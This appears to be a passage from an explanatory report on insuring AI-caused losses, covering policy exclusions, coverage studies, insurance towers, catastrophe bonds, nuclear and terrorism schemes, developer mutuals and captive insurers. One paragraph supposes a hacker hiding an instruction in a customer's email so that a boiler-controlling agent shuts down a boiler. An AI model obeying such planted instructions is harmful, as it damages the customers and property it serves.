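Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Hamilton excludes professional claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* says that a definition broad enough to include predictive text may backfire, because courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer. Insurance litigator Alana McMullin said in July that there was no leading case yet on how courts would read these exclusions (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

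### A burst pipe under four policies

Suppose a heating company maintains boilers for local shops and lets an AI agent control them remotely. The agent confuses two addresses and switches off the boiler at a bookshop closed for the holidays. A pipe freezes and bursts. The water ruins $600,000 of books, and the shop loses $200,000 in sales while the building dries out. The shop sues the heating company for $800,000.

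| Policy | Why it might pay | Why the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | The company accidentally damaged somebody else's property | The company deployed the agent on purpose; the policy excludes professional services; CG 40 47 applies |
| Professional liability | The agent made a mistake in a service that the company sells | The policy excludes property damage, or covers only mistakes by people |
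| Cyber | A computer system caused the loss | Nobody broke in, and the policy doesn't cover bad decisions by software |
| Affirmative AI | The policy expressly covers property damage from AI outputs | The agent runs on a model that isn't on the schedule |

If none of the policies mentions AI, general liability is probably the company's best chance of coverage. But a separate article in National Law Review lists several ways to dispute such a claim using terms unrelated to AI. The general liability insurer might argue that harm from a deliberately deployed system is not an accident, or that the agent was performing a professional service. The professional liability insurer might then argue that the work was ordinary maintenance.

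Coverage could also be unclear when an AI acts without human involvement, as the heating company's agent did. *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents part of a patient's record. If a doctor reads the record and misses the mistake, the claim looks like ordinary malpractice. It is less clear that a professional policy covers the harm if the false note triggers a prescription without anyone reading it.

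The answer would change again if a hacker had hidden an instruction in a customer's email telling the agent to shut down the boiler, because the company could then claim on its cyber policy. But Leung and colleagues say it is unsettled whether such a prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. Even if it does, many cyber policies exclude damage to physical property.

Coverage also depends on how the bookshop words its lawsuit. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls this problem "classification risk". The law firm warns that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy independently. The heating company might therefore buy all four and find that each insurer had assumed another would pay.

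Affirmative cover should avoid most of this. Testudo, a startup that sells AI liability insurance through Lloyd's, designed a claims-made policy that covers property damage caused by reliance on AI outputs or interaction with them. It also covers bodily injury, copyright claims, leaked data and other people's financial losses. The bookshop's lawyers would still have to show that a command to a boiler is an "output". At launch, Testudo planned to turn away AI developers and companies that customise a foundation model to build their own applications. The heating company could therefore have bought a policy if it had used a supplier's agent, but perhaps not if it had built its own.

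### Available, filed and attached

An exclusion affects the heating company only if the insurer has added it to the company's policy. ISO made its three forms available to insurers, which usually have to file a form with a state regulator before using it. In many states, an insurer can then use the form unless the regulator objects within a set time. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may add only to the policies of its riskier customers, or never use.

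AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions immediately. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that an AIG spokesman said in October 2026 that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

The most detailed count of filings comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, so insurers could use them. Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 as exclusions for general liability policies, but they probably include other types, because the full count also covers umbrella policies, packages for small businesses, and professional liability.

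The 2,369 records don't show how many insurers or policies there are, because one form filed in 40 states may produce 40 records. The records average about 47 for each state or district, and each form could apply to thousands of policies or none. The count also leaves out most of the "non-admitted" market, where insurers can sell unusual cover without filing their forms.

Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, told Big "I" that regulators had approved over 41% of the AI exclusions filed by insurers and rejected less than 1%. Most of the rest were presumably still pending. Reasons for rejection included overly broad wording and a missing definition of generative AI. About 40% of the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's main policy has reached its limit. An insurer may therefore stop covering the largest AI claims while the main policy continues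 to cover smaller ones.

Nobody has published a count of the AI exclusions attached to policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the forms took effect, Testudo's co-founder George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but his company sells cover for the losses they exclude. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions that don't mention AI.

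### How Leung and colleagues mapped the market

Leung and colleagues (2026) examined which AI losses insurers claim to cover. They checked 55 threats, such as hallucination, prompt injection and deepfake fraud, against 14 affirmative products, six existing kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently gave each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes, using AI models to help find sources and check for consistency.

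| Code | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | – |

Among affirmative products, AIUC's policy covered the most threats, 44, while Munich Re's aiSure covered only 12 because it guarantees a model's performance. Nine affirmative products covered copyright infringement, nine covered attempts to fool a model with altered inputs, and eight covered hallucination. No affirmative product covered losses from employees using AI without permission or from false claims to investors about a company's AI. No product of any kind covered the losses an insurer itself would accumulate from a failure at one model supplier.

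The 52.7% is the share of positions that were affirmative, not the share of AI losses that insurers cover. It is about half partly because the researchers chose 14 affirmative products among their 26 items. Each combination also counts equally, whether an insurer has sold ten policies or a million. But Aon puts the silent share of exposure at more than 90%, the same figure as in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which an Aon executive co-wrote.

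The researchers relied on public documents, so if an insurer's website said that a product covers hallucination, they coded it as affirmative coverage, though the contract may be narrower. They therefore call their affirmative figures an upper bound. Their count of exclusions may be too low, because they coded the ISO forms as excluding only the three threats that the published wording directly captures. Reading those forms as broadly as Berkley's exclusion, which they coded as applying to 39 threats, would raise the number of excluded combinations from 91 to as many as 127.

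A companion study compared the threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy), which caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. This mismatch may partly reflect news coverage, because model drift is much less likely to be reported than a faked video call.

### What silent cyber cover cost

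Insurers have already paid heavily for cyberattacks, a new risk they hadn't priced, under policies written without such attacks in mind. This cover is called "silent cyber", and the largest dispute over it followed the NotPetya attack of 2017.

Merck claimed on its property policies, which covered all risks except those they excluded. The US government had blamed NotPetya on the Russian military, and the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. In 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled for Merck. He noted that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had not changed the exclusion, so Merck could reasonably expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. The insurers still in the case settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

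Clearer wording would have let Merck's insurers charge for covering cyberattacks or exclude them in advance, and spared both sides years of litigation. After NotPetya, Lloyd's told its insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses. Leung and colleagues see the recent spread of AI insurance policies and AI exclusions as a similar response.

It is harder to exclude AI from a liability policy than to exclude hacking from a property policy, because AI's role in a loss is often less clear. Merck would have had no loss if hackers had never released NotPetya, but the builder who used AI for his estimate might have made the same mistake with a calculator. Leung and colleagues say the question with AI is often whether it caused the loss, was a tool somebody used, was the product that failed or was just part of the background.

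Customers may also find it harder to replace the coverage they lose. Rosanes notes that when ISO addressed cyber risk in its general liability forms, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors among insurers that file their forms with the states. Testudo and Armilla sell AI coverage through Lloyd's, but small builders may not know about it.

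### Marsh's objection and the insurers' reasons

In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, asked leading insurers not to exclude AI. Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote that exclusions would be a "backward step" that would increase disputes, and that Marsh would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. On a call with investors that month, he said that much AI risk is an evolution of existing risks and that it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The burst pipe illustrates this, since the damage would be the same if an employee had switched off the wrong boiler.

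Insurers answer that they need the option to exclude AI. Lam told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, an underwriter who is uneasy about one part of a risk might refuse the whole customer. The heating company would probably rather have general liability cover without AI than no cover at all. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would probably increase over time. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found nearly eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. Insurers also told Fenwick's lawyers and others that AI systems are opaque, that losses from them are hard to model and that one failure could affect many customers.

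Lam's argument is strongest for narrow exclusions. An insurer that fears a fault in a shared model can exclude or sublimit that event and still cover the builder's estimate, whereas CG 40 47 excludes both. Marsh represents buyers, so it has a reason to oppose exclusions, but its chief executive, John Doyle, also pointed out that there had been very few AI claims so far.

The two sides disagree less about agents. Studer told investors he wasn't certain that any AI risk was entirely new to insurance, but he acknowledged in his letter "genuinely novel exposures" from agents and autonomous decisions. Verisk is considering another optional exclusion for agentic AI. Insuraviews expects some insurers to write exclusions with exceptions for customers who disclose their AI use and let the insurer audit it.

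## Who can pay for losses too large for one insurer

A company that wants more cover than any one insurer will sell can buy it in layers from several, an arrangement that insurers call a tower. The lowest layer pays first, and each higher layer pays only after the loss has used up the one below.

Suppose a payments company lets AI agents send money for its customers. It bears the first $10 million of any loss and buys $200 million of cover above that. Insurer A sells the first $40 million. Insurers B, C and D split the next $60 million in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and ten more insurers take equal shares of the last $100 million. One weekend the agents pay the wrong accounts, and the company owes its customers $150 million.

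| Part of the loss | Who owes it | Who bears it after reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The company | The company |
| Next $40 million | A | A $15 million, reinsurer $25 million |
| Next $60 million | B $30 million, C $18 million, D $12 million | B $18 million, C $18 million, D $12 million, reinsurer $12 million |
| Last $40 million | Ten insurers, $4 million each | Ten insurers, $2 million each, reinsurer $20 million |

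A had bought reinsurance for anything above $15 million. B had reinsured 40% of its share, and the ten top insurers had each reinsured half. They all happened to use the same reinsurer, which pays $57 million, more than any of the fourteen insurers. Layers divide one big loss well, but if a few reinsurers cover the insurers in many companies' towers, the accumulation moves to those reinsurers without getting smaller.

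When several firms share a layer, a leader usually sets the terms and the others follow. Proskauer's *Lloyd's Sets The Guardrails For Broker-Originated Reinsurance Structures* (2026) describes a new venture, Cortina, that will use money from the investment firm Blackstone to take a fixed 3% or 5% of eligible reinsurance contracts arranged by Aon. It should start in January 2027 if Lloyd's gives final approval. Lloyd's requires lead reinsurers to provide at least 25% of the capacity in structures of this kind. Cortina isn't an AI venture, but similar followers could add capacity for AI risks. They would also copy the leader's mistakes, and a leader pricing an AI risk has little evidence to base the price on.

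The top of a tower is the hardest part to price. The table shows the pure premium for two layers, using the three earlier loss curves for claims against a developer and a 2% chance of a claim each year.

| Exponent c | First $100 million | Next $900 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.88 million | $0.11 million |
| 1.5 | $1.00 million | $0.34 million |
| 1 | $1.19 million | $1.15 million |

The estimates differ by about a third for the lower layer and tenfold for the upper one.

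### What is on sale and what developers want

Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models has limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it had raised its limit to $25 million per organisation. Later products don't seem to have higher limits. Cowbell's policy for AI agents goes on sale in January 2027 and is for small and medium-sized US businesses (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

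Testudo's George Lewin-Smith told Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would buy, and could afford, billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist. If each insurer covered $50 million, it would take 40 insurers to provide $2 billion of cover. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

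A developer might fail to get cover because nobody will sell it, or because the developer won't pay what insurers ask. Lewin-Smith didn't say what price the developers would accept, so we can't tell from his remark which reason applies.

Insurers suggested to Trout a price of 6% to 10% of the limit for developers' catastrophe cover, which is much higher than the pure premiums in the table. An insurer that covers only a handful of developers can't rely on pooling, so it may want to hold nearly the whole limit as capital. If capital costs 8% a year, the $900 million layer costs $72 million a year before counting any expected claims. An insurer and a developer could therefore agree on the probability of a claim and still disagree widely on price.

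Trout expects insurers to stop offering cover for losses well past $500 million. The industry has money (it paid $32.5 billion after the September 11 attacks), but insurers are unwilling to commit it to a risk they don't understand. Marsh's Nick Studer says there is "too little capacity in every aspect" of the risk from the AI investment boom, though he adds that this is changing. New investors would help with a shortage of capital, but they would help less if a reinsurer suspects the developer knows something about the risk that it doesn't.

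Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data, standards and catastrophe models. They expect these policies to cover ordinary business uses first, and most of the money for developers' largest losses to come from other sources.

### Borrowing from bond investors

With a catastrophe bond, investors cover an insurer's losses from a disaster. Suppose an insurer wants $200 million of protection against hurricanes for three years. Investors put $200 million into a trust, which holds it in safe assets. They get the money back after three years unless a qualifying hurricane strikes, in which case the insurer takes some or all of it to pay claims.

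The insurer pays the investors for taking this risk, and their bids set the price. If they expect to lose 1% of their money a year and want another 8% for risking it, the insurer pays $18 million a year on top of what the safe assets earn. The trust can't run out of money the way a weak reinsurer can, but every dollar of protection ties up a dollar of cash. Trout and colleagues report that these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

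A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a stated speed, and an AI bond could pay out when a named model has been offline for 24 hours. But if the model kept running and gave thousands of firms bad tax advice, that bond would pay nothing. A bond could instead pay based on the insurer's actual claims, but investors might then have to leave their money in the trust for years while courts decided who owed what.

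Some researchers hope that bond prices would reflect what investors collectively know about AI disasters. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because developers hold most of the useful information and somebody would have to assess the risk before investors could bid sensibly. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes seldom cause stock market crashes. A disaster at a leading AI company might well cause one, so investors would probably want more than 8% on AI bonds.

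### The nuclear pools and the Price-Anderson Act

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents to work from, and none wanted to cover a reactor alone, so they formed pools. Each member pledged a fixed amount and took a share of every reactor's premiums and losses. By 1957 the pools could offer $60 million of liability cover.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy that cover. It added $500 million from the government and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. The operator's cover also paid on behalf of anyone else found liable, such as the maker of a faulty valve, so insurers didn't have to worry about claims for the same accident under a dozen suppliers' policies.

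In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money with the industry's. The owners of all the large reactors must now share any losses above the first layer, up to a maximum for each reactor. Trout and colleagues put the first layer at about $500 million and the second at about $13 billion. They say the government pays the third, but for large reactors the Act now commits Congress only to decide how to compensate victims for any remaining losses.

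If a nuclear reactor accident causes $3 billion of harm to the public, insurers pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners split the other $2.5 billion, which comes to about $26 million for each of roughly 95 reactors. The owners pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens, so nobody has to agree in advance on how likely one is.

The pools had another way to handle that disagreement for the first layer. They put a large part of each premium in a reserve and, after ten years, refunded what claims had not used. An insurer could start with a cautious price, and the utilities would recover much of the excess if claims turned out lower than it had assumed. This might suit the two underwriters who disagreed fivefold about how often developers would face claims, since they could charge the higher price and base the refund on ten years of claims. For AI, though, a refund after ten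 years would depend mostly on claims involving models that nobody still used.

The only serious test of the prices came in 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then in the first layer. Nobody has ever had to pay into the second layer. As described earlier, insurers judged the risk of core damage better than the government did. The insurers' liability business has been profitable.

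The nuclear insurance pool also seems able to tell riskier plants from safer ones. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the surcharges that the pool's engineers add for individual plants agree fairly well with the safety regulator's reports. The pool's members now keep more of the risk and pass less to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence. But their maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957. Their record shows that they could price about the first $500 million of losses, but not that anyone could have priced the total losses from a Chernobyl-scale accident in the United States.

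Cleaning up the Three Mile Island plant itself cost about $1 billion, but its owner had $300 million of property insurance. In 1980 utilities set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover more of their own losses after an accident.

### A mutual owned by AI developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Their premiums pay for claims, and any money left over belongs to them. Trout proposes that governments push frontier developers to form one by requiring each to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it alone owned. If developers refused to cooperate, the government could threaten to make insurance companies form a pool and sell developers the cover, probably at a higher price.

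Few developers could join a mutual. Suppose five do, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of a $2 billion loss. The pure premium is $40 million each per year, so the mutual collects $200 million a year and needs ten years to collect enough to pay for one loss. The chance that at least one member has a loss in those ten years is 64%. With 95 members on the same terms, the mutual would collect $3.8 billion in its first year.

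A five-member mutual could use the Price-Anderson method and collect most of the money from its members after a loss. If one member caused a $2 billion loss, each member would owe up to $400 million. If that member went bankrupt, the other four would owe $500 million each, possibly while customers were leaving and regulators were shutting down their models. Trout also expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation.

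So the mutual would pool little risk. It would spread one developer's loss among its rivals and over time, and would need outside insurers to spread it further. Trout and colleagues say NEIL works with ordinary insurers and reinsurers, and they want an AI mutual to do the same, but they don't expect those firms to provide most of the money.

Their better argument is that a mutual could improve safety. An insurer with five customers can study each one more closely than an insurer with 10,000 can. If each member bears a fifth of the others' losses, it has a reason to object when a rival neglects safety. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done for their industry's safety programmes. Rajiv Dattani of AIUC has proposed that a mutual should enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research (Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier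 AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*).

It is less clear that AI developers would let their peers inspect them. A utility in Ohio loses little by showing an engineer from Georgia how its reactor works, but an AI developer would be showing its main competitor how it trains its models. The competitor might learn more about making a better product than about preventing accidents. The mutual insurer could hire its own staff and keep each member's secrets from the rest, but it would then lose much of the peer pressure that Trout values.

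### Terrorism cover before and after September 11

Before 2001, American insurers usually charged nothing extra for terrorism cover, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

Reinsurers soon excluded terrorism from their contracts, which left insurers holding a risk they had expected to pass on. Most states then let insurers exclude it as well. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks it could get only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million, which was about 275 times the earlier price per dollar of cover.

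Banks often lend only against insured buildings, so some construction projects stopped. Airlines also had trouble flying without cover. Trout and colleagues estimate the total economic loss at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion from loss of life and property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and think the retreat of insurers made it worse. They worry that a disaster covered by silent AI policies could lead to the same rush of exclusions.

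The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires US insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers. The government pays part of the claims if the Treasury certifies an attack and the industry's losses are large enough. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion.

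An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. It charges insurers nothing in advance for this coverage, though it may have to recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders across the country.

The programme brought insurers back, and firms began to sell models of terrorism risk. Insurers now charge some industries more than others. Nobody knows whether their prices are right, because in the programme's first two decades the Treasury never certified an attack. Trout says underwriters have little faith in the models but prefer them to having none.

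The government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. It would be inexpensive, could start before anyone agreed on a backstop, and might uncover silent exposure, meaning AI losses that existing policies cover without mentioning them. Insurers' estimates would probably vary widely, as they did for cyberattacks, but that would still be an improvement on 2001, when most insurers had not tried to estimate their losses from terrorism.

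### A public backstop and the incentive to take care

Trout and colleagues suggest covering AI catastrophes in layers, with private insurers and the developers' mutual paying the first losses and the government paying losses above those. Developers might pay for the government's layer in advance, at a price set by law. Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have also called for a US government backstop.

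Someone would have to decide when the government's layer applied. For terrorism, the Treasury can at least ask whether an attacker meant to terrorise people. If terrorists used a chatbot to help make a virus, the result would count as terrorism, an AI accident and a pandemic, and the officials running two public programmes might each expect the other programme to pay. For slower harms, such as years of bad medical advice, even the start of the event would be hard to date.

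The main objection to public money is that it would make developers less careful. Suppose a precaution costs the industry $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $200 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The precaution saves society an average of $100 million a year, so it is well worth its cost. The table shows how much it saves developers under different rules.

| Most that developers can lose | Average yearly saving to them | Do they pay for the precaution? |
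|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| $50 billion, all they own | $25 million | No |
| $13 billion, with the government paying the rest | $6.5 million | No |

Developers may already take too little care because bankruptcy limits what they can lose, as the second row shows. This problem gets worse under the third row. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and industry oppose shielding developers from liability on these grounds. Congress has not settled the matter.

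Trout and colleagues reply that a government would feel bound to rescue victims and vital industries after a disaster, whatever it had said beforehand, so it may as well admit this and get something in return. In the example, the precaution saves the government $93.5 million a year. Developers would pay the $30 million for the precaution if the government cut their premium by the amount it saves, or refused to cover those who didn't adopt it.

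This answers the objection only if the government charges properly and checks. The nuclear scheme did fairly well, since it made the industry bear the first $13.5 billion of losses and, according to Trout and colleagues, has earned the government a modest net income. They call the terrorism programme an outright subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

An AI premium would be at least as hard for a government to set as for an insurer, and the companies paying it would lobby for a low one. The government's one advantage is that it can run secret tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, and Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from these tests. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout also considers using prediction markets, where people bet on events, to help set the government's price, though he says they need much more work.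 A condition such as "no cover without this safeguard" may be easier to get right than a price.

One proposal in the report by Trout and colleagues would widen developers' liability by making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer still owed its victims. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another even without a mutual insurer.

### When the payers fail too

Trout and colleagues treat scenarios above roughly $50 billion as almost uninsurable in private markets. Some of the disasters they discuss are far larger. They put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion, over 700 times the first two Price-Anderson layers combined.

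These sources of money would run out at different points. Insurers keep their reserves largely in bonds and shares, and AI companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. An AI disaster that crashed the market would shrink insurers' reserves as claims arrived, and even insurers that had sold no AI policies would lose reserves. A mutual owned by AI developers would run short sooner, because its members' own shares would have crashed. The cash backing a catastrophe bond would probably survive, but it would amount to only a few hundred million dollars.

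A government can go further, because it can borrow and tax. It can move the cost of a $10 trillion disaster from the victims to other taxpayers and to later years, as long as there is still an economy to tax. If there isn't, nobody outside the disaster is left to pay. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues for licensing and testing before release, on the grounds that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all rest on the assumption that money can make up for the harm afterwards. Bloomberg Law says insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilizational scale.

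Insurance premiums stop reflecting how severe a disaster could be once the losses exceed roughly what the insurer can pay. A mutual with $10 billion loses the same $10 billion whether a disaster costs $20 billion or ends civilization, so it has no financial reason to charge more to cover the second. It would still press developers for safeguards against the worst disasters if those safeguards also prevented smaller ones that it would have to pay for.

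## Self-insurance and captive insurers for AI developers

Insurers sell AI policies with limits in the tens of millions of dollars, while the biggest developers could face losses in the billions. A developer has to pay for any losses it can't insure. It may do this through a captive insurer, which is an insurance company it owns. A captive has policies, premiums and a licence like any other insurer, but the developer still bears its own losses because it owns the captive.

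### Five ways to keep a loss

The simplest way to self-insure is to pay losses from general funds. A developer that loses a $20 million lawsuit pays from the same bank account it uses for salaries and computing bills. It needs no licence and pays no premium, but it has to find the money whenever a loss occurs.

A more cautious developer might put $100 million in a separate account as a reserve for future lawsuits. But the directors can still spend that money on chips next year, and in a bankruptcy the company's other creditors can usually claim it. Under US accounting rules, the company can't record the reserve as an expense until a particular loss is probable and it can estimate the amount.

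A captive is a separate insurance company that holds the money set aside for losses. A pure captive insures only its owner and the owner's other companies. Its assets must go to its policyholders and creditors first, so the owner can't spend them as freely as it could spend an earmarked reserve.

A developer that doesn't want to run an insurer can rent a cell, which is a separate part of a licensed company owned by an insurance manager. Each cell has its own customer, capital and claims. The law in places such as Vermont and Guernsey stops one cell's creditors from taking another cell's money. Renting a cell is quicker than forming a captive, but a cell that holds $5 million can't pay more than that in claims.

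Several companies can also own a group captive together, as in the mutual that Trout proposes for AI developers.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who bears a loss, before any reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| General funds | The developer | The developer |
| Earmarked reserve | The developer, in a separate account | The developer |
| Pure captive | An insurer the developer owns | The developer's corporate group |
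| Rented cell | A separate part of somebody else's insurer | The developer, which supplied the cell's capital |
| Group captive | An insurer several companies own | All the owners, in agreed shares |

### Setting up a captive

To form a pure captive in Vermont, the leading US home for captives, a developer would hire an actuary to estimate the losses, write a business plan and apply to the state's insurance regulator for a licence. Vermont requires at least $250,000 in capital for a pure captive, but the regulator can demand far more, and surely would from a captive that had promised to pay $100 million. A management firm usually keeps the captive's accounts and files its reports, so the captive may have no employees.

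The captive sells the developer a liability policy with a limit of $500 million. It keeps the first $100 million of any loss and reinsures the next $400 million. The developer pays the captive $40 million a year, of which $30 million goes to the reinsurers. That $30 million is 7.5% of the reinsurers' limit, within the range that insurers suggested to Trout for developers' catastrophe cover. The captive keeps the other $10 million, and the developer invests $90 million of capital in it. Before expenses, the captive therefore starts with $100 million, enough to pay its full share of one loss.

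Reinsurers generally deal only with insurers, so a captive insurer lets an AI developer buy reinsurance without paying for an ordinary insurer's expenses and profit. A reinsurer may still refuse to sell if it suspects the developer of hiding something.

A captive is usually licensed in only one place. If a hospital will buy the developer's model only with cover from a well-known licensed insurer, the developer can pay such an insurer to issue the policy and pass the risk to the captive, an arrangement called fronting. The fronting insurer might charge 5% to 10% of the premium, or $2 million to $4 million here. It still owes the claim if the captive can't pay, so it asks for security, typically a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay).

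A US company may also be unable to deduct the premiums it pays to its captive. Companies can normally deduct insurance premiums from their taxable income, but not money they set aside for their own losses, so courts ask whether the captive's policy is genuine insurance. Since the Supreme Court's 1941 decision in *Helvering v. Le Gierse*, they have applied two main tests. The policy must shift risk away from the policyholder, and the insurer must distribute risk across enough separate exposures that its results don't depend heavily on one customer's loss.

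A captive that covers only its parent usually doesn't count as insurance for US tax purposes. In 1989 an appeals court refused to let the hospital company Humana deduct the premiums it paid its captive for its own cover, but allowed the deduction for its subsidiaries' cover. The IRS has since accepted a captive that insured 12 sister companies of roughly similar size, and one that got more than half of its premiums from unrelated customers. An AI developer that divided itself into 12 subsidiaries would not really spread its risk if they all sold the same model, because one fault could cause losses at all of them at once.

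Passing the tests mainly lets the group take its deduction earlier. An insurer can deduct most of its estimate for a claim soon after the accident, while the developer would have to wait until it paid. On an $80 million lawsuit that takes three years to settle, this brings forward a tax saving of up to $16.8 million at the 21% federal rate.

### Where the money comes from after a loss

When someone sues the developer, it reports the claim to its captive. The captive, or a claims firm it hires, checks the policy, negotiates and pays. The table shows three possible losses, each starting with a fully funded captive.

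| Loss | Captive pays | Reinsurers pay | Parent pays directly | Total cost to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $80 million | nothing | nothing | $80 million |
| $450 million | $100 million | $350 million | nothing | $100 million |
| $5 billion | $100 million | $400 million | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion |

After the $80 million loss, the group is $80 million poorer, as it would have been without a captive. The captive has $20 million left and can't pay another full loss until the parent tops it up.

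The arrangement works best for the $450 million loss, because reinsurers outside the group bear $350 million of it. But the captive may have to pay victims the full $450 million before the reinsurers reimburse it, and it has only $100 million in cash. It needs either reinsurers that agree to pay in advance or a loan from its parent.

The $5 billion loss exhausts the captive's $500 million policy, and the parent bears the remaining $4.5 billion. In total, the group bears 92% of the loss. Raising the policy limit to $5 billion wouldn't help unless the captive also bought more reinsurance, because the parent would have to supply the additional $4.5 billion needed to pay the claim.

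### Setting a premium with only one customer

An ordinary insurer loses customers if it charges too much and loses money if it charges too little. A pure captive's only customer is its owner, so it loses business to a rival only if the owner decides to buy elsewhere. If the captive charges too little, the owner covers the shortfall.

Either of the two underwriters who earlier disagreed fivefold about how often developers face claims could set this captive's premium, because the developer would supply $100 million in total either way. On the middle of the three loss curves, the pure premium for the first $100 million of losses is $1 million if the chance of a claim is 2% a year, and $5 million if it is 10%. The captive actually keeps $10 million in premium, and the developer invests $90 million of capital. If the captive kept only $1 million, the developer would have to invest $99 million.

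Some outsiders check the price. The regulator wants the premium and capital to be high enough to pay claims, and the tax authority may object to a premium inflated to increase the deduction. The reinsurers' quote comes from a real market, but it's a poor guide to expected losses. A reinsurer that held its whole $400 million limit as capital, at a cost of 8% a year, would need $32 million for that alone. The captive can therefore infer very little from the $30 million price about how often the reinsurer expects a claim.

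A captive's premium can still affect behaviour inside the company. Suppose the captive charges $7 million to the division that sells agents and $3 million to the one that sells a chatbot, and offers each a discount for better safeguards. Managers who care about their division's profits then have a reason to take precautions. The captive can also see internal incident reports that the developer might not show an outside insurer. But if the chief executive wants to favour agents, nobody outside the company can stop the captive from lowering the agent division's premium.

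### When the loss also weakens the parent

A captive's money is less safe when its parent needs it, and a large loss can create that need. Suppose the developer has $6 billion in cash when the $5 billion loss occurs, and owes cloud companies $3 billion over the next year. Paying the uninsured $4.5 billion would leave it with $1.5 billion, half of what it owes them. In an ordinary year it could cover the gap with revenue or by selling shares, but the accident may have driven customers away and sharply lowered the share price.

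If the developer goes bankrupt, the victims must compete with the cloud companies for its remaining assets. The captive can pay its $100 million and the reinsurers their $400 million, provided the captive has the cash. Regulators sometimes let captives lend money back to their parent companies. If the captive had lent its $100 million to the developer, it would be another creditor in the bankruptcy.

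A letter of credit that secures a fronting insurer can also fail to help, because the issuing bank may demand cash from the developer at the same time as the victims do.

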